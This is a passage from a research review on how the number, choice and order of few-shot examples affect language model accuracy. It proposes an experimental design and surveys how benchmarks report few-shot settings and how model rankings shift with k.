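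The method also has an overlap problem. Within one draw, the one-example prompts contain different examples, but the 20-example prompts all contain the same examples in different orders. The spread between shuffles therefore measures sensitivity to which example is chosen at k = 1, sensitivity to example order at k = 20, and a mixture of the two in between.

Schoch and Ji then tried to find examples that work well in any order. They scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it, and made one set from the six highest-scoring examples and another from the six lowest. Both sets gave much steadier results than random examples across different orders and numbers of examples. But random examples gave higher accuracy when the prompt had more than one example.

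They ask whether this points to a general trade-off between performance and robustness. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model, Llama-2-13B, on one dataset. The steadiness of the low-scoring set is also easy to explain without a trade-off. Accuracy with these examples stayed about the same as with no examples, so the model may not have been using them, in which case their order wouldn't matter.

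### A design that separates the effects

No experiment described so far varies the number of examples while controlling for all of these problems. The following design would do so for one model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

1. Draw ten sets of 512 reviews, with no review in more than one set. From each set, make nested prompts of 8, 32, 128 and 512 examples, so that each larger prompt contains the smaller ones. Half the examples are positive at every size.
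2. Put each prompt in three random orders. This gives 30 prompts at each shot count.
3. Make a second version of the three shorter sizes, with neutral text added at the start to match the length of the 512-example prompt.
4. Make further versions in which a planted word goes with the positive label. Include no counterexamples, exactly two, or a quarter of the examples. Half of the counterexamples are negative reviews with the word, and half are positive reviews without it.
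5. Test the ordinary and padded prompts on 1,000 similar reviews and 1,000 from another source. Test the prompts with the planted word on 1,000 reviews where it agrees with the label and on the same reviews where it conflicts.

| Type of prompt | Numbers of examples | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8, 32, 128, 512 | 120 | 240,000 |
| Padded | 8, 32, 128 | 90 | 180,000 |
| Planted word, no counterexamples | 8, 32, 128, 512 | 120 | 240,000 |
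| Planted word, two counterexamples | 8, 32, 128, 512 | 120 | 240,000 |
| Planted word, a quarter counterexamples | 32, 128, 512 | 90 | 180,000 |
| Total | | 540 | 1,080,000 |

The last type needs no separate eight-example prompts because a quarter of eight is two. Testing the model without examples on all four test sets would take another 4,000 answers. Repeating three ordinary prompts at each shot count, to measure the variation from random decoding, would take 24,000. The total is about 1.1 million answers, roughly twice as many as Schoch and Ji needed for one model and one dataset.

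Comparing a prompt with its padded version shows the effect of length, and comparing padded prompts with the 512-example prompt shows the effect of new content at a fixed length. Neutral text can itself have effects, so a few prompts should instead be padded with repeated copies of their examples. The two versions with counterexamples show whether reliance on the planted word depends on the number of counterexamples or their share. Testing each prompt on both sources gives the shift gap at every k.

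Testing ten sets of examples in three orders each is a compromise between measuring order sensitivity and measuring selection sensitivity. If the sets are about equally sensitive to order, this design measures order sensitivity as precisely as 21 orders of a single set would, which is enough to detect a halving of it about 85% of the time. The estimate of selection sensitivity is less precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value. The model should answer freely, and the experimenter should record unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

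If each review and its label take 30 tokens, processing every prompt afresh for every question would take about 7.8 billion tokens. Caching, which stores the model's calculations for text it has already read, would reduce this to about 37 million newly processed tokens, mostly from the test reviews. The model must still attend to the cached prompt for each question. Golchin and colleagues estimate that the computation this requires grows in proportion to the prompt's length, whereas the computation required to process a prompt afresh grows with the square of its length.

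A much smaller version could test only the claim about order. It would use 30 prompts with 8 ordinary examples and 30 with 512, and run each prompt on 500 similar reviews, for a total of 30,000 answers. Messing recommends running a small pilot first to find the main sources of error. In a test on MMLU, asking every question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then more prompts.

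### What do benchmarks report?

Benchmarks and model developers use different numbers of examples. Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025) found in *La Leaderboard* that the Open LLM Leaderboard used 0 to 5 examples, depending on the task. Mistral-7B's developers mostly stayed in that range but used 8 for the school math word problems in GSM8K. The Llama 3 and OLMo reports focused on results without examples, while the Gemini reports used 0 to 10, including settings called "variable-shot".

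La Leaderboard compares 50 models on 66 datasets in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Multiple-choice tasks generally get one example for each answer option, so that each option is correct once. A task with four options gets four examples, in random order. Other tasks get three examples if the prompt is complicated, two if it is a simple question, and none if its structure is already clear. The examples can take up at most 2,048 tokens, so that the leaderboard can include models with short context windows.

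The rule for multiple-choice tasks prevents label imbalance, but it also makes the number of examples depend on the task, so comparing tasks can't show the effect of extra examples. Grandury and colleagues also ran each model only once on each task, so their results don't show how much the scores depend on the choice or order of examples. They kept the number of examples low partly to save energy, but the evaluation still took 661 hours of computing.

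Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts from other sources of error. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Even studies of long prompts often don't test the effect of example order. Golchin and colleagues did not vary the order because Bertsch and colleagues had found that it matters little with many examples. But that finding came from classification tasks, and one of the four main datasets that Golchin and colleagues used consists of mathematics problems.

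### Do model rankings change with the number of examples?

In the results of Dwivedi and Soni, the ranking of the models depends heavily on k.

| Rank by F1 | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

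Some of these differences are within the margin of error. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B led Gemini Flash Lite by 0.907 to 0.886, but their 95% intervals overlap almost completely. Llama 3.3 70B's fall to last place with two examples is too large to be explained by which 200 test items were chosen. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.525 without examples, 0.865 with one, and 0.553 with eight, so it could look competitive or very weak depending on how many examples a benchmark uses.

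*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of deception detection, also found that models respond differently to extra examples. Its scores are averages over several random seeds. On the MU3D dataset, Llama 3.1 kept improving as examples were added, while Gemma 2 declined after a certain point. GPT-4o first improved and then declined.

Neither study shows how the models would rank with a typical set of examples. Dwivedi and Soni used only one set at each shot count, so some of the changes in rank may be due to the particular examples used. The reading program could also affect the ranking. With the first program, Llama 3.3 70B would have ranked fourth instead of first when given no examples.
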